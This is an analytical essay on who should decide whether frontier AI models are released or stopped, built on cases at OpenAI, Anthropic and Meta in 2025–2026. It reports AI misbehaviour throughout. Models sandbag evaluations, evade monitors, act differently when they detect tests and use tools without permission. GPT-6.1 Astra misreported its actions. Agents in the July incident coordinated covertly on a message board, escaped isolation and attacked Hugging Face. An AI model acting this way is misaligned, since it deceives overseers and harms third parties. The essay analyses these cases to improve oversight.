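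The court test has some merit because officials can misread an evaluation and may have political reasons to favour one company over another. A judge who demands evidence protects developers from both.

The burden of proof would fall on officials, who know less about the model than its developer and would probably have to rely on tests that the developer ran. They would have to show that a catastrophe was "imminent", and by the time they could, it might be too late to prevent much of the harm. A law could instead require the developer, which has the evidence, to show that the model is safe enough.

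Some companies now argue, at least on paper, for moving in that direction. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* holds that certain major training runs should not continue without structured safety documents. It also admits that nobody can yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to test models before release, though calling for public testing does not amount to calling for a public veto. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for AI legislation and writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. A cautious company benefits from rules that also bind its competitors, so there is no need to doubt its sincerity.

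### Should a company decide on its own dangerous product?

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model did badly on alignment tests. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agreed with the decision but argued that OpenAI should not have made it. Companies have a strong financial interest in offering the best model. A company that behaves well this month may not do so next month, and a competitor may take advantage of its restraint. Jackson also pointed to OpenAI's record, including that it took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. On this view, governments should assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

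The usual reply is that governments know much less than companies do. Officials arrive late and see what the company shows them, and governments cannot match company salaries. Officials also have little of the operational context needed to tell a real warning from a broken test. An official who fears blame may refuse too much, since few people will notice the benefits lost when a model isn't released. A mistake by a single national regulator also affects every company, while companies that decide separately can make different mistakes.

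In the worked case from the economic models, a fully informed company with a bias of *b* causes the public an expected loss of *b*², while an unbiased official who knows the best release only to within a range of *r* causes an expected loss of *r*²/12. The official therefore does better when *r* is less than about 3.5 times *b*.

If the company's bias is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the official has to narrow the answer down to a range of about 0.35 to do as well as the company, which takes real knowledge of the model. If the bias is 0.3, an official who knows nothing does slightly better than the company. Who should decide therefore depends on how large the knowledge gap is compared with the bias, and showing only that governments know less or that companies are biased doesn't settle it.

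Officials have biases too. If an official with a range of 0.3 also prefers releases that are too narrow by 0.1, the expected loss rises from 0.0075 to 0.0175. This is worse than leaving the decision to a company with a bias of 0.1, but far better than leaving it to one with a bias of 0.3, where the expected loss would be 0.09.

The cancelled release is evidence that companies do not always give in to commercial pressure, especially because the cancellation came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Jackson also notes that investors had begun to react badly to news about unsafe models, so companies have some financial reason not to rush. But OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety rules that take competitors' behaviour into account, which is close to an admission that competition affects what they consider acceptable. A bias that grows when a rival is ahead is a particular problem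 because several companies could have it at the same time.

Distant overseers do know less about a system than its operators, but they can narrow the gap. The FAA relied on Boeing's description of the 737 MAX, but pollution inspectors in Gujarat learned where to look by visiting factories. Government evaluators have begun to examine AI models directly. In late September, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, and had done so more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. The institute still learned something important about the model, but it published the finding almost four weeks after the release began, too late to affect the launch.

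An official could also withhold approval until the company produces particular evidence, as an uninformed director can in Aghion and Tirole's model. This would not catch a danger that nobody had thought to test for, but a company could no longer go ahead on the strength of an assurance, as TSB's board did. OpenAI has started to admit outside assessors to its premises, which could narrow the gap further.

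Authority can also be divided, which the argument tends to overlook. In the worked case, a limit fixed beforehand did better than either full delegation or a ruling by an uninformed superior. A government could set such limits for the most dangerous abilities and leave everything below them to the companies, which know more about ordinary releases and would bear most of the consequences of getting them wrong. The case for government authority applies to releases, and perhaps restarts, but not to emergencies, because an official who hears of an incident three days or even three hours later cannot decide whether to stop the system.

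### Whether anyone has used these powers

O'Brien asked Kolter whether the SSC had ever halted a release or required changes to one. Kolter declined to answer because the committee's proceedings are confidential. The AI policy lawyer Nathan Calvin told O'Brien that the commitments behind the committee could matter a great deal if directors took them seriously, or could "just be the words on paper", and that nobody outside yet knew which.

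It is hard to tell why a committee has never objected to a release. The directors may approve whatever they see, or they may be willing to refuse but have seen nothing to object to. If the committee would object to one release in ten, the chance that it would object to none of 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If it would object to one in twenty, the chance is about 36%. Executives who expect an objection may also fix the problem before the committee meets, in which case the committee's power to object has an effect without being used.

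OpenAI has committed to documenting its Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, so it presumably knows how often the group has advised against a release and how often leadership has overruled it. It could publish both numbers each year without revealing anything about a particular model. No count of overruled warnings, or anything comparable, is available for any of the six companies.

At least one case allows a comparison between the written rule for stopping a model and what staff did. According to 日本時事新聞, on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training used a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. Staff stopped the work about two and a half hours after that. A reader of the August rule would have expected a pause after 30 minutes. The delay may still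 have complied with the rule if the alert did not count as top priority, or if staff judged that the limited connection could do little harm. OpenAI has since described a central control system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, but someone still has to decide to give that instruction.

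## AI release decisions on the public record

The written rules show who may approve a release, but not what happens when some staff have doubts. Outsiders have some information about that for only a handful of AI releases, most of them at OpenAI. The best documented is a ChatGPT update of April 2025, because OpenAI published an account of it and journalists later interviewed former employees.

### The GPT-4o update

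GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI updated its personality and skills every few months. OpenAI put each candidate version through automated tests, safety checks and an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Experienced staff also talked to each candidate to judge how it felt to use, which OpenAI informally called a "vibe check".

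Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidates for the April update and narrowed them to a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers from one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back every day. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said that HH felt off because it pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. The team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem, which AI researchers call sycophancy.

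OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a weaker warning. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy among themselves but only the vaguer remark reached the launch review.

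OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, although its published guidelines discouraged the behaviour and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold an update with good results solely because of testers' subjective remarks. It launched the update, called HH, which reached all users on Friday 25 April.

It is not publicly known who made that choice. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report that he personally overruled the team, and OpenAI wrote only that "we" made the choice. Neither the reporters nor OpenAI mention the Safety Advisory Group or the board. The disagreement seems to have been between groups of staff who all worked on ChatGPT, so it is hardly an example of a remote board ignoring the people who knew the product.

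Users complained about the flattery immediately. One mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback was quick, but it restored the March version, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged was also too flattering. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. That March, Altman had received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had, and he had asked colleagues to look into them. OpenAI did not introduce a less flattering default model until August. *The New York Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations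 with ChatGPT, but nobody has shown how many of them either version caused.

### Why the figures prevailed

An A/B result fits on one line of a launch summary, and a manager who has never used the new version can compare it with the previous result. An expert tester's impression is harder to pass on. The manager may not know whether the tester complains about every update, and each person who repeats the remark may soften it. "It flatters people so much that they will stop trusting it" can easily become "slightly off", which gives nobody a clear reason to act. A manager who launches can also point to the figures if the launch goes badly, while one who blocks a popular update has to defend someone else's impression.

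The A/B test was also poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers. It then judged the result partly by the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to flatter users would do well on the test. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, the training and the review shared an error, so the review added little.

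Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault in its behaviour, and testers say that 60% of faulty updates and 15% of sound ones feel off. If testers complain about an update, the chance that it is faulty is about 31%. Suppose also that 90% of sound updates do well in A/B tests. If 95% of faulty ones do well too, because users like being flattered, a good result leaves the chance of a fault at about 32%. If only 30% of faulty ones did well, the same result would lower it to about 13%. Managers who treat a good A/B result as evidence against the testers' complaint are assuming that the test can detect what the testers noticed.

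OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It had previously used its tests for deception and hallucination mainly to track progress. It also promised to:

- add sycophancy tests to the launch process
- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision
- let volunteers try some versions before launch
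- block launches on the strength of qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good.

A sycophancy test measures this particular impression, but it will not help with the next strange behaviour, which nobody will have thought to measure. The promise to act on qualitative signals is therefore the most valuable one. It is also the hardest to keep, because OpenAI did not specify how strong such a signal must be or who may block a launch over it. Commercial pressure also continued. HH had won its A/B tests partly by bringing people back every day, and in October 2025 Turley told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

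### Slowing down and releasing GPT-6 Astra

In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on its own tests, it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, and quoted a White House official as saying that the company had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

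| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Early August | Slowed work on Astra because it could not rule out a Critical rating |
| 18 August | Announced a pause in some model work and a rewrite of its *Preparedness Framework* |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run under new safety and security requirements |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
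| 3 September | Began the release, but reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers |

OpenAI slowed down because it could not rule out that Astra was dangerous, so the evaluators did not have to prove that it was. The *Challenger* engineers, by contrast, had been expected to prove that launching was unsafe.

Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. An executive who saw only the first score would have had no reason to ask for this test. Astra did much better on it than the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws along the way. In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer underneath.

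The argument for releasing Astra rested largely on comparisons with Sol. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with forbidden cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol 59%. OpenAI also gave the models very hard tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

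The main evidence against release was that Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being caught and could get past the company's monitors in some sabotage tasks. OpenAI pointed out that it had instructed the model to evade the monitors in these tests, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But the case for release depended heavily on good scores, which are weaker evidence when a model can hide what it can do.

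OpenAI found no attacks in its test with the tempting targets, but Britain's AI Security Institute later observed unsanctioned attacks in its own simulations. According to Jackson, the model invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The tasks were different, so the results do not strictly contradict each other, but the government evaluators had found a problem that did not appear in OpenAI's main published results.

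OpenAI's announcements of 1 and 3 September do not name the person who approved the release or mention the Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by two advocacy groups, noted that the committee was overseeing the investigation of OpenAI's July security incident, but found no public information about the committee's part in the decisions that led up to the incident.

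The advocacy groups also objected that OpenAI's framework contained no specific safeguards for models at the Critical level, although the company had planned to add them before any model reached that level. In their view, OpenAI was improvising its protections. A company is more likely to hold itself to a standard it set before it had a finished model to release, although safeguards written in 2025 might not have suited the problems of 2026.

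The evidence that the committee had intervened in earlier releases is better. Its chair, Zico Kolter, had declined to discuss this with O'Brien, but on 12 May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He added that its requests for information had delayed models on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

Part-time directors can therefore slow a release at OpenAI by asking for more data. This is a sensible way for people with little operational context to use formal authority, much like Aghion and Tirole's director who waits for proof before approving. The details of both formal requests remain secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the delays made the models safer. The lack of resistance might mean that executives respect the committee, or that the delays it requested caused little trouble.

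The August slowdown may have put OpenAI at a disadvantage against its closest rival, which was not slowing down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that Anthropic had said days earlier that its safeguards made such a pause unnecessary. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. Several senior safety staff had already gone, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. If Freedman is right, staff who cannot stop a release still have some real authority, because they can quit and are hard to replace.

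### Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the successor to Astra less than four weeks after releasing Astra. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* broke the news earlier that day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Saachi Jain, by then head of safety systems, explained the reasons. Kanchwala reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other of how it reported its own actions. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that the model tried to hide what it had or hadn't done and used outside tools and services without asking permission.

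OpenAI had strong reasons to release the model anyway. It planned to launch the model in October and could have announced it at its developer conference on 29 September. Gangwar reported that people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in tasks done without human help. Exceeding instructions and misreporting results would do the most harm in those tasks, because nobody is watching each step.

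Researchers raised the concerns and Jain announced the reasons, but the public reports do not establish who made the decision. Under OpenAI's rules, it would normally fall to the chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. If the product team wanted to launch and Altman or the board committee refused, this would be a rare public example of distant decision-makers exercising oversight well. If the safety staff recommended cancelling and everyone above them agreed, it would mainly be evidence that executives will listen to a clear test result.

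The contrast with GPT-4o suggests that the form of a warning matters a lot. In April 2025 the sceptics had an impression, while the supporters had figures. In September 2026 OpenAI was testing for the behaviour that worried the sceptics, so they had figures too. OpenAI also blocked a launch because of a deception test, keeping a promise it had made after the GPT-4o update. Nobody outside the company knows whether it would now cancel a launch because experienced testers disliked a model that had passed every test.

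OpenAI does not always hold back a model that gets a worse result than the previous one either. It released GPT-6 Astra, which was harder to monitor than Sol. The decline in GPT-6.1 may have been larger or more dangerous, but the press reports give no scores or thresholds, so outsiders cannot check whether the company applied a consistent standard.

Jackson expected some people to dismiss the cancellation as a publicity stunt, since calling a product too dangerous to sell makes it sound powerful. He thought many people working on AI sincerely believed in the dangers. OpenAI also intends to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so it lost this version and some time but kept the underlying work.

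### What OpenAI's directors learned late

OpenAI's board once had much less influence over releases. Helen Toner, a director until November 2023, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch and learned about it on Twitter. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had since joined the board, replied in *The Economist* that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That may be why executives did not think the launch needed the board's attention. But if executives alone decide which releases are important enough to mention, they can keep the board from questioning the others.

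In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India through its search engine, Bing. A joint safety board of Microsoft and OpenAI was supposed to approve such tests beforehand but had not done so. Keach Hagey writes in *The Optimist* (2025) that OpenAI's independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Microsoft at first told *The New York Times* that the tests had not used GPT-4. It later confirmed that they had, and said that the joint board had approved them afterwards.

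OpenAI's reply to its former directors was more general. Taylor cited a law firm's review, which concluded that worries about product safety were not the reason the old board dismissed Altman in 2023. That conclusion did not settle whether executives had kept the directors properly informed.

The joint board came up again at the Musk trial in May 2026. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports testimony from Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI. She testified that the model in question had not posed a huge risk, but she thought the company should still have set a strong precedent because it would need reliable procedures once its models became more powerful. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI. The jury sided with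 Altman, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict does not show whether these releases were sound.

### Anthropic's limited release of Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic faced a decision much like the later one about Astra. Its model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, chiefly so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. It released a safer version in June. Dianne Penn, one of its heads of product management, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that version. Little is public about who argued for the restriction or whether anyone at Anthropic opposed it.

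Anthropic and OpenAI both chose how widely to release a model rather than simply whether to release it, as the director does in Ottaviani's model. A limited release suits executives who are unsure of the evidence. They can admit more users later if they were too cautious. If they weren't cautious enough, fewer people can misuse the model in the meantime, and the first users may find faults that the company's evaluators missed. Someone must still decide when to widen the release, and by then paying customers may be waiting.

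### The decisions that stay private

These cases are a poor sample of AI releases. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o decision only after users noticed the fault, and confirmed the GPT-6.1 cancellation after a newspaper reported it. OpenAI itself offered Axios the news of the Astra slowdown. Companies have good reason to publicise restraint, which reassures regulators and customers, but little reason to describe a launch that went ahead despite an objection and caused no obvious trouble. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026, and there is no comparable public account of whether any of its staff had doubts about them.

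Some cases of restraint are also missing from the public record. The public learned about the SSC's two formal requests for delay only because Musk sued OpenAI and a lawyer questioned Kolter under oath. Companies that nobody has sued may have more such cases.

Even the GPT-4o decision is hard to judge without knowing about the routine approvals of the model's other updates. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Managers had some excuse for discounting expert testers' remark that the April update seemed slightly off if testers had said the same about most of the five. If testers had said it only about the April update, the remark should probably have stopped the launch. OpenAI could find out by checking its testers' notes on the other updates.

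## OpenAI's July 2026 security incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of this, so the important decisions were about the incident rather than about release. Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs more than six weeks before the break-in.

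The fullest account is the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The company was running many copies of its models as agents, each on its own task. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they had started leaving messages for one another in shared internal software that OpenAI calls a message board. Much of the case depends on which staff knew about the message board and how they interpreted it.

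### Who knew what, and when

| Date in 2026 | Days since first sighting | What people knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | 0 | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | Nothing that OpenAI has made public |
| 27 June | 32 | Responders traced an alert to a hacking evaluation and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
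| 5 July | 40 | Responders found an intruder's administrator account in the shared software, but their leaders did not know about the message board | Opened a security incident and took the software offline |
| 7 July | 42 | The leaders still did not know | Evaluations resumed |
| 11 July | 46 | Nobody at OpenAI knew that its agents had begun to breach Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16–17 July | 51–52 | Hugging Face announced that unidentified AI agents had attacked it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
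| 19 July | 54 | A new alert led responders to the same evaluation | Began stopping it |
| 20 July | 55 | OpenAI realised that its agents had attacked Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation |
| 21 July | 56 | The public learned that OpenAI was responsible | OpenAI published a statement |

The first recorded decision about whether to stop came 32 days after the first sighting. A pause on 27 June would have come 14 days before the breach. Keeping the evaluations off on 7 July, four days before the breach, would have prevented it. OpenAI learned about the breach nine days after it began and told the public a day later.

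The last delay followed an alert just after noon UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring, and gained administrator access to part of its infrastructure.

OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face partly by luck. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because its attacker had used them. If Hugging Face had not noticed the attack, OpenAI might still have found the link in its own records, but it would have taken longer.

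### Did the leaders lack context?

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response on 5 and 6 July did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. WIRED reported that Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, wrote on X that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point".

Their response is consistent with this. They treated the problem as a break-in through faulty software, so they fixed the fault, removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the software and warned its maker. The rebuild also wiped the message board, but only as a side effect. None of these steps dealt with agents that had learned to look for each other's messages. OpenAI had trained the main model while the message board existed. Its agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July and had a new message board later that day. Leaders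 who knew that agents were sharing their discoveries would have had good reason to doubt that one repair was enough.

But the leaders had other evidence. Responders had found an administrator-level break-in on 5 July, and the repairs included cancelling the agents' credentials, so somebody presumably suspected the agents. Jake Williams, a security specialist, asked WIRED why OpenAI had not watched the tests more closely if it had signs that agents were attacking the software. The leaders could also have asked whether anyone had seen the agents do anything similar before, and two groups of staff could have answered yes. Like TSB's directors, the leaders did not need technical knowledge to ask.

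### Did people with context misjudge it?

Missing information is a much weaker explanation for the on-call staff's advice on 27 June against stopping. By then, responders had identified the evaluation and found that its agents were using the shared software to exchange messages and move through the network. The staff who gave the advice were close to the system in time, skill and organisation.

IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes Williams calling the failure to add monitoring after such a discovery "nothing short of negligence".

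A more sympathetic explanation is that staff would have expected the evaluation to set off alarms, because ExploitGym asks models to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Staff had to distinguish attacks the test called for from attacks it did not, and the two can look alike. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff handled that month or how many were harmless. If there were dozens, the advice was a routine judgement that turned out badly, but it is much harder to defend if this was the only one.

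Still, a pause would have cost little, because no customers depended on the evaluation and OpenAI could have restarted it. If a needless pause wasted $100,000 of computing and staff time, and an escape did $10 million of damage, pausing would be the better choice as long as it had more than about a 1% chance of preventing an escape. Responders had just found agents moving through the network, so they would have struggled to justify a lower estimate.

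It is unclear whether the on-call staff could have ordered a stop. OpenAI wrote that they "advised" that stopping was not required, which suggests that someone else may have had the authority to decide, but the company did not say who. If the staff did have that authority, it made no difference, because they saw no reason to use it.

OpenAI has not identified the team that saw the message board in May or said whether that team told anyone. When WIRED asked why staff who knew about the message board had apparently not told Stuckey and other executives, a spokesperson said only that, in hindsight, OpenAI could have responded earlier.

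### Was the context split between teams?

Each group knew part of what had happened. The May team had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet. The June responders knew that agents in one evaluation were doing something similar, and the July responders knew that somebody had taken over the shared software. The staff who trained the main model could have worked out that it had learned its habits while the message board was available. Together, these facts suggested that the problem was partly in the models and would return even after the software was repaired.

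OpenAI's later descriptions support this reading. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI explained that it had first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks. A security engineer who finds a break-in will normally look for the vulnerability and fix it, while an alignment researcher is more likely to ask why the model was looking for vulnerabilities. That question should have delayed the restart on 7 July. The technical report acknowledges that recognising this kind of behaviour can take specialists from several teams.

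Information was also split between companies. From 16 to 20 July, Hugging Face knew that it had been attacked, while OpenAI had the evidence of who did it. The two companies were in contact on 17 July, but OpenAI was asking as a worried customer.

This explanation is the most comfortable one for OpenAI, because it means no one in particular is to blame and a better process would fix the problem. But it does not excuse the advice of 27 June. The responders knew about the message board, the movement through the network and the name of the evaluation from a single investigation, and that was enough to justify a pause without more information from other teams.

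The evidence best fits a combination of two failures. Staff with enough context misjudged the situation in June, and what they knew did not reach the leaders in July, probably because different teams were handling what looked like different problems. The incident is weaker evidence against distant authority than it first appears. The leaders lacked a relevant fact that people closer to the system knew, but there is no public evidence that anyone who knew it wanted to stop. Judging by their advice ten days earlier, the on-call staff would probably also have restarted the evaluations if they had made the decision on 7 July. Leaders who seldom saw agents misbehave might even have found the message board more alarming than did staff who dealt with odd behaviour every week.

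Senior decision-makers' authority was useful once the alarm was clear. Executives received regular reports, and by 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. It later put its largest planned training run on hold and delayed Astra. An on-call engineer could not have ordered most of these steps. OpenAI also briefed its Safety and Security Committee regularly during the response, according to a statement it first published on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). It has not said in any of its accounts that the committee or the Safety Advisory Group knew about the earlier warnings.

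### New rules for stopping and restarting

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day as the technical report, OpenAI promised clearer rules on when to escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

OpenAI plans to list the kinds of behaviour that staff must escalate and the response required at each level of severity. Its examples include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and getting past another company's security controls. The May team had already seen the first two. With such a list, it would have had to report what it saw without first deciding whether it mattered. However, leaders will also receive more trivial reports.

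OpenAI also plans to specify who may pause or end an activity, isolate a system, notify other companies and approve a restart. Approval of the restart matters most in this incident. It is not publicly known who approved the one on 7 July or what that person had to check. A rule requiring the approver to consult everyone who had handled a related alert would probably have revealed the message board.

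The most concrete change is a rule that responders should pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. The alerts come from software that monitors a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while it works. OpenAI aims to send them within 30 minutes of the software detecting something worrying. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

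On 27 June the staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false, which they could not have done because it was genuine. But the rule covers only the most serious alerts, such as violations of a critical security boundary. OpenAI has not explained whether the June alert would have qualified, and someone would still have to classify the next one.

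OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company made the calculation after using what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of such behaviour. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the breach, did not prevent it.

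Staff also need to be able to carry out an order to stop. Responders began shutting down the evaluation on 19 July and had fully blocked it by the next day. By 23 July they had reported that all use of the main model's family was off, but OpenAI later found another version running and shut it down on 29 July. An executive who had ordered the shutdown could have wrongly believed for up to six days that it was complete. The company has since been building tools to find and halt evaluations by task, agent or type of work.

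OpenAI was still developing many of these plans when it published them in August. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI said on 18 November that it now monitored its models in most internal and external uses, including all internal uses involving tools. Wider monitoring addresses the gaps in detection, but it doesn't show whether the rules on escalation and restarting are effective.

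### How far to trust the accounts

Almost everything known about the decisions inside OpenAI comes from OpenAI, which had reasons to word its account carefully. Attorneys general from 15 states had asked it to preserve evidence, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena. OpenAI's two documents of 26 August differ in how much the company admits. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the shorter post it wrote that they "should have".

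OpenAI's admissions about the sighting in May and the advice of 27 June are the most credible parts of its account, because they make the company look worse and it had no obvious reason to invent them. The claim that leaders did not know about the message board deserves more caution, because it protects the people with the most to lose. It is still quite plausible, since a restart after two days would be hard to explain if the leaders had known.

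The technical report is 37 pages long, but it covers the advice of 27 June in one sentence and does not give the staff's reasons. OpenAI explained that it was separately reviewing its processes for responding to such incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that Hugging Face's report included code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's was almost all text. Outsiders therefore have less to check in OpenAI's report.

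OpenAI may also have left out related events. In late August, outside researchers found that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had used a German-language website for programmers as another message board in May. OpenAI had known about this for weeks without disclosing it, according to a Reuters report of 4 September cited by The Next Web. Leaving it out of the Hugging Face report was not necessarily misleading, since it was a separate episode, but it means outsiders cannot assume OpenAI has disclosed every early warning.

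OpenAI invited outside investigators. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their work for METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, examined about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

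The outside investigators could not investigate OpenAI's staff. Their agreement with the company covered seven questions about the models and the agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded OpenAI's safeguards, investigation process and planned fixes. The May sighting and the alert of 19 July fell outside that period. The advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July fell within it, but none of the questions was about staff decisions. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. Their investigation therefore provides good evidence of what the agents did, but almost none about which of the three readings is right.

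Other terms limited their independence. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, although they stated that the report noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models, which they needed because the records were too long to read unaided. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

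Wijk and colleagues also disclosed in a footnote that they had worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting investigators in future. This worry affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and agreeing redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. Their candour is a good sign, but investigators who need a company's permission to return still have a reason to be gentle with it.

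*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". The complaint about scope is fair, though the word is strong. In OpenAI's defence, it let the investigators in while its own inquiry was still under way, and twice invited them back after they pointed out gaps in the data. But it could also have asked them to interview the on-call staff. The Rogers Commission questioned engineers and managers under its own authority, and even the law firm that Cruise hired interviewed 88 people. The June responders could do a lot to settle the matter by saying what they thought was happening, whom they told, and whether they could have stopped the run themselves.

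### The incidents at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their own models had broken into outside companies during tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) reported three such cases at Anthropic and one at Meta, where a model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictitious target. Anthropic and Meta both traced their cases to the contractor Irregular, which had mistakenly given the models internet access.

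Anthropic said its staff had not noticed at first, and it stopped testing its models on cybersecurity problems after disclosing the cases. These accounts do not establish who first noticed a problem, whom they told or how long a decision took, so they cannot show whether either company escalated warnings better than OpenAI did. They do point to a different kind of distance, because another company had helped to run the test environment that contained the mistake, and a developer's own staff may not have known how the contractor had set it up.

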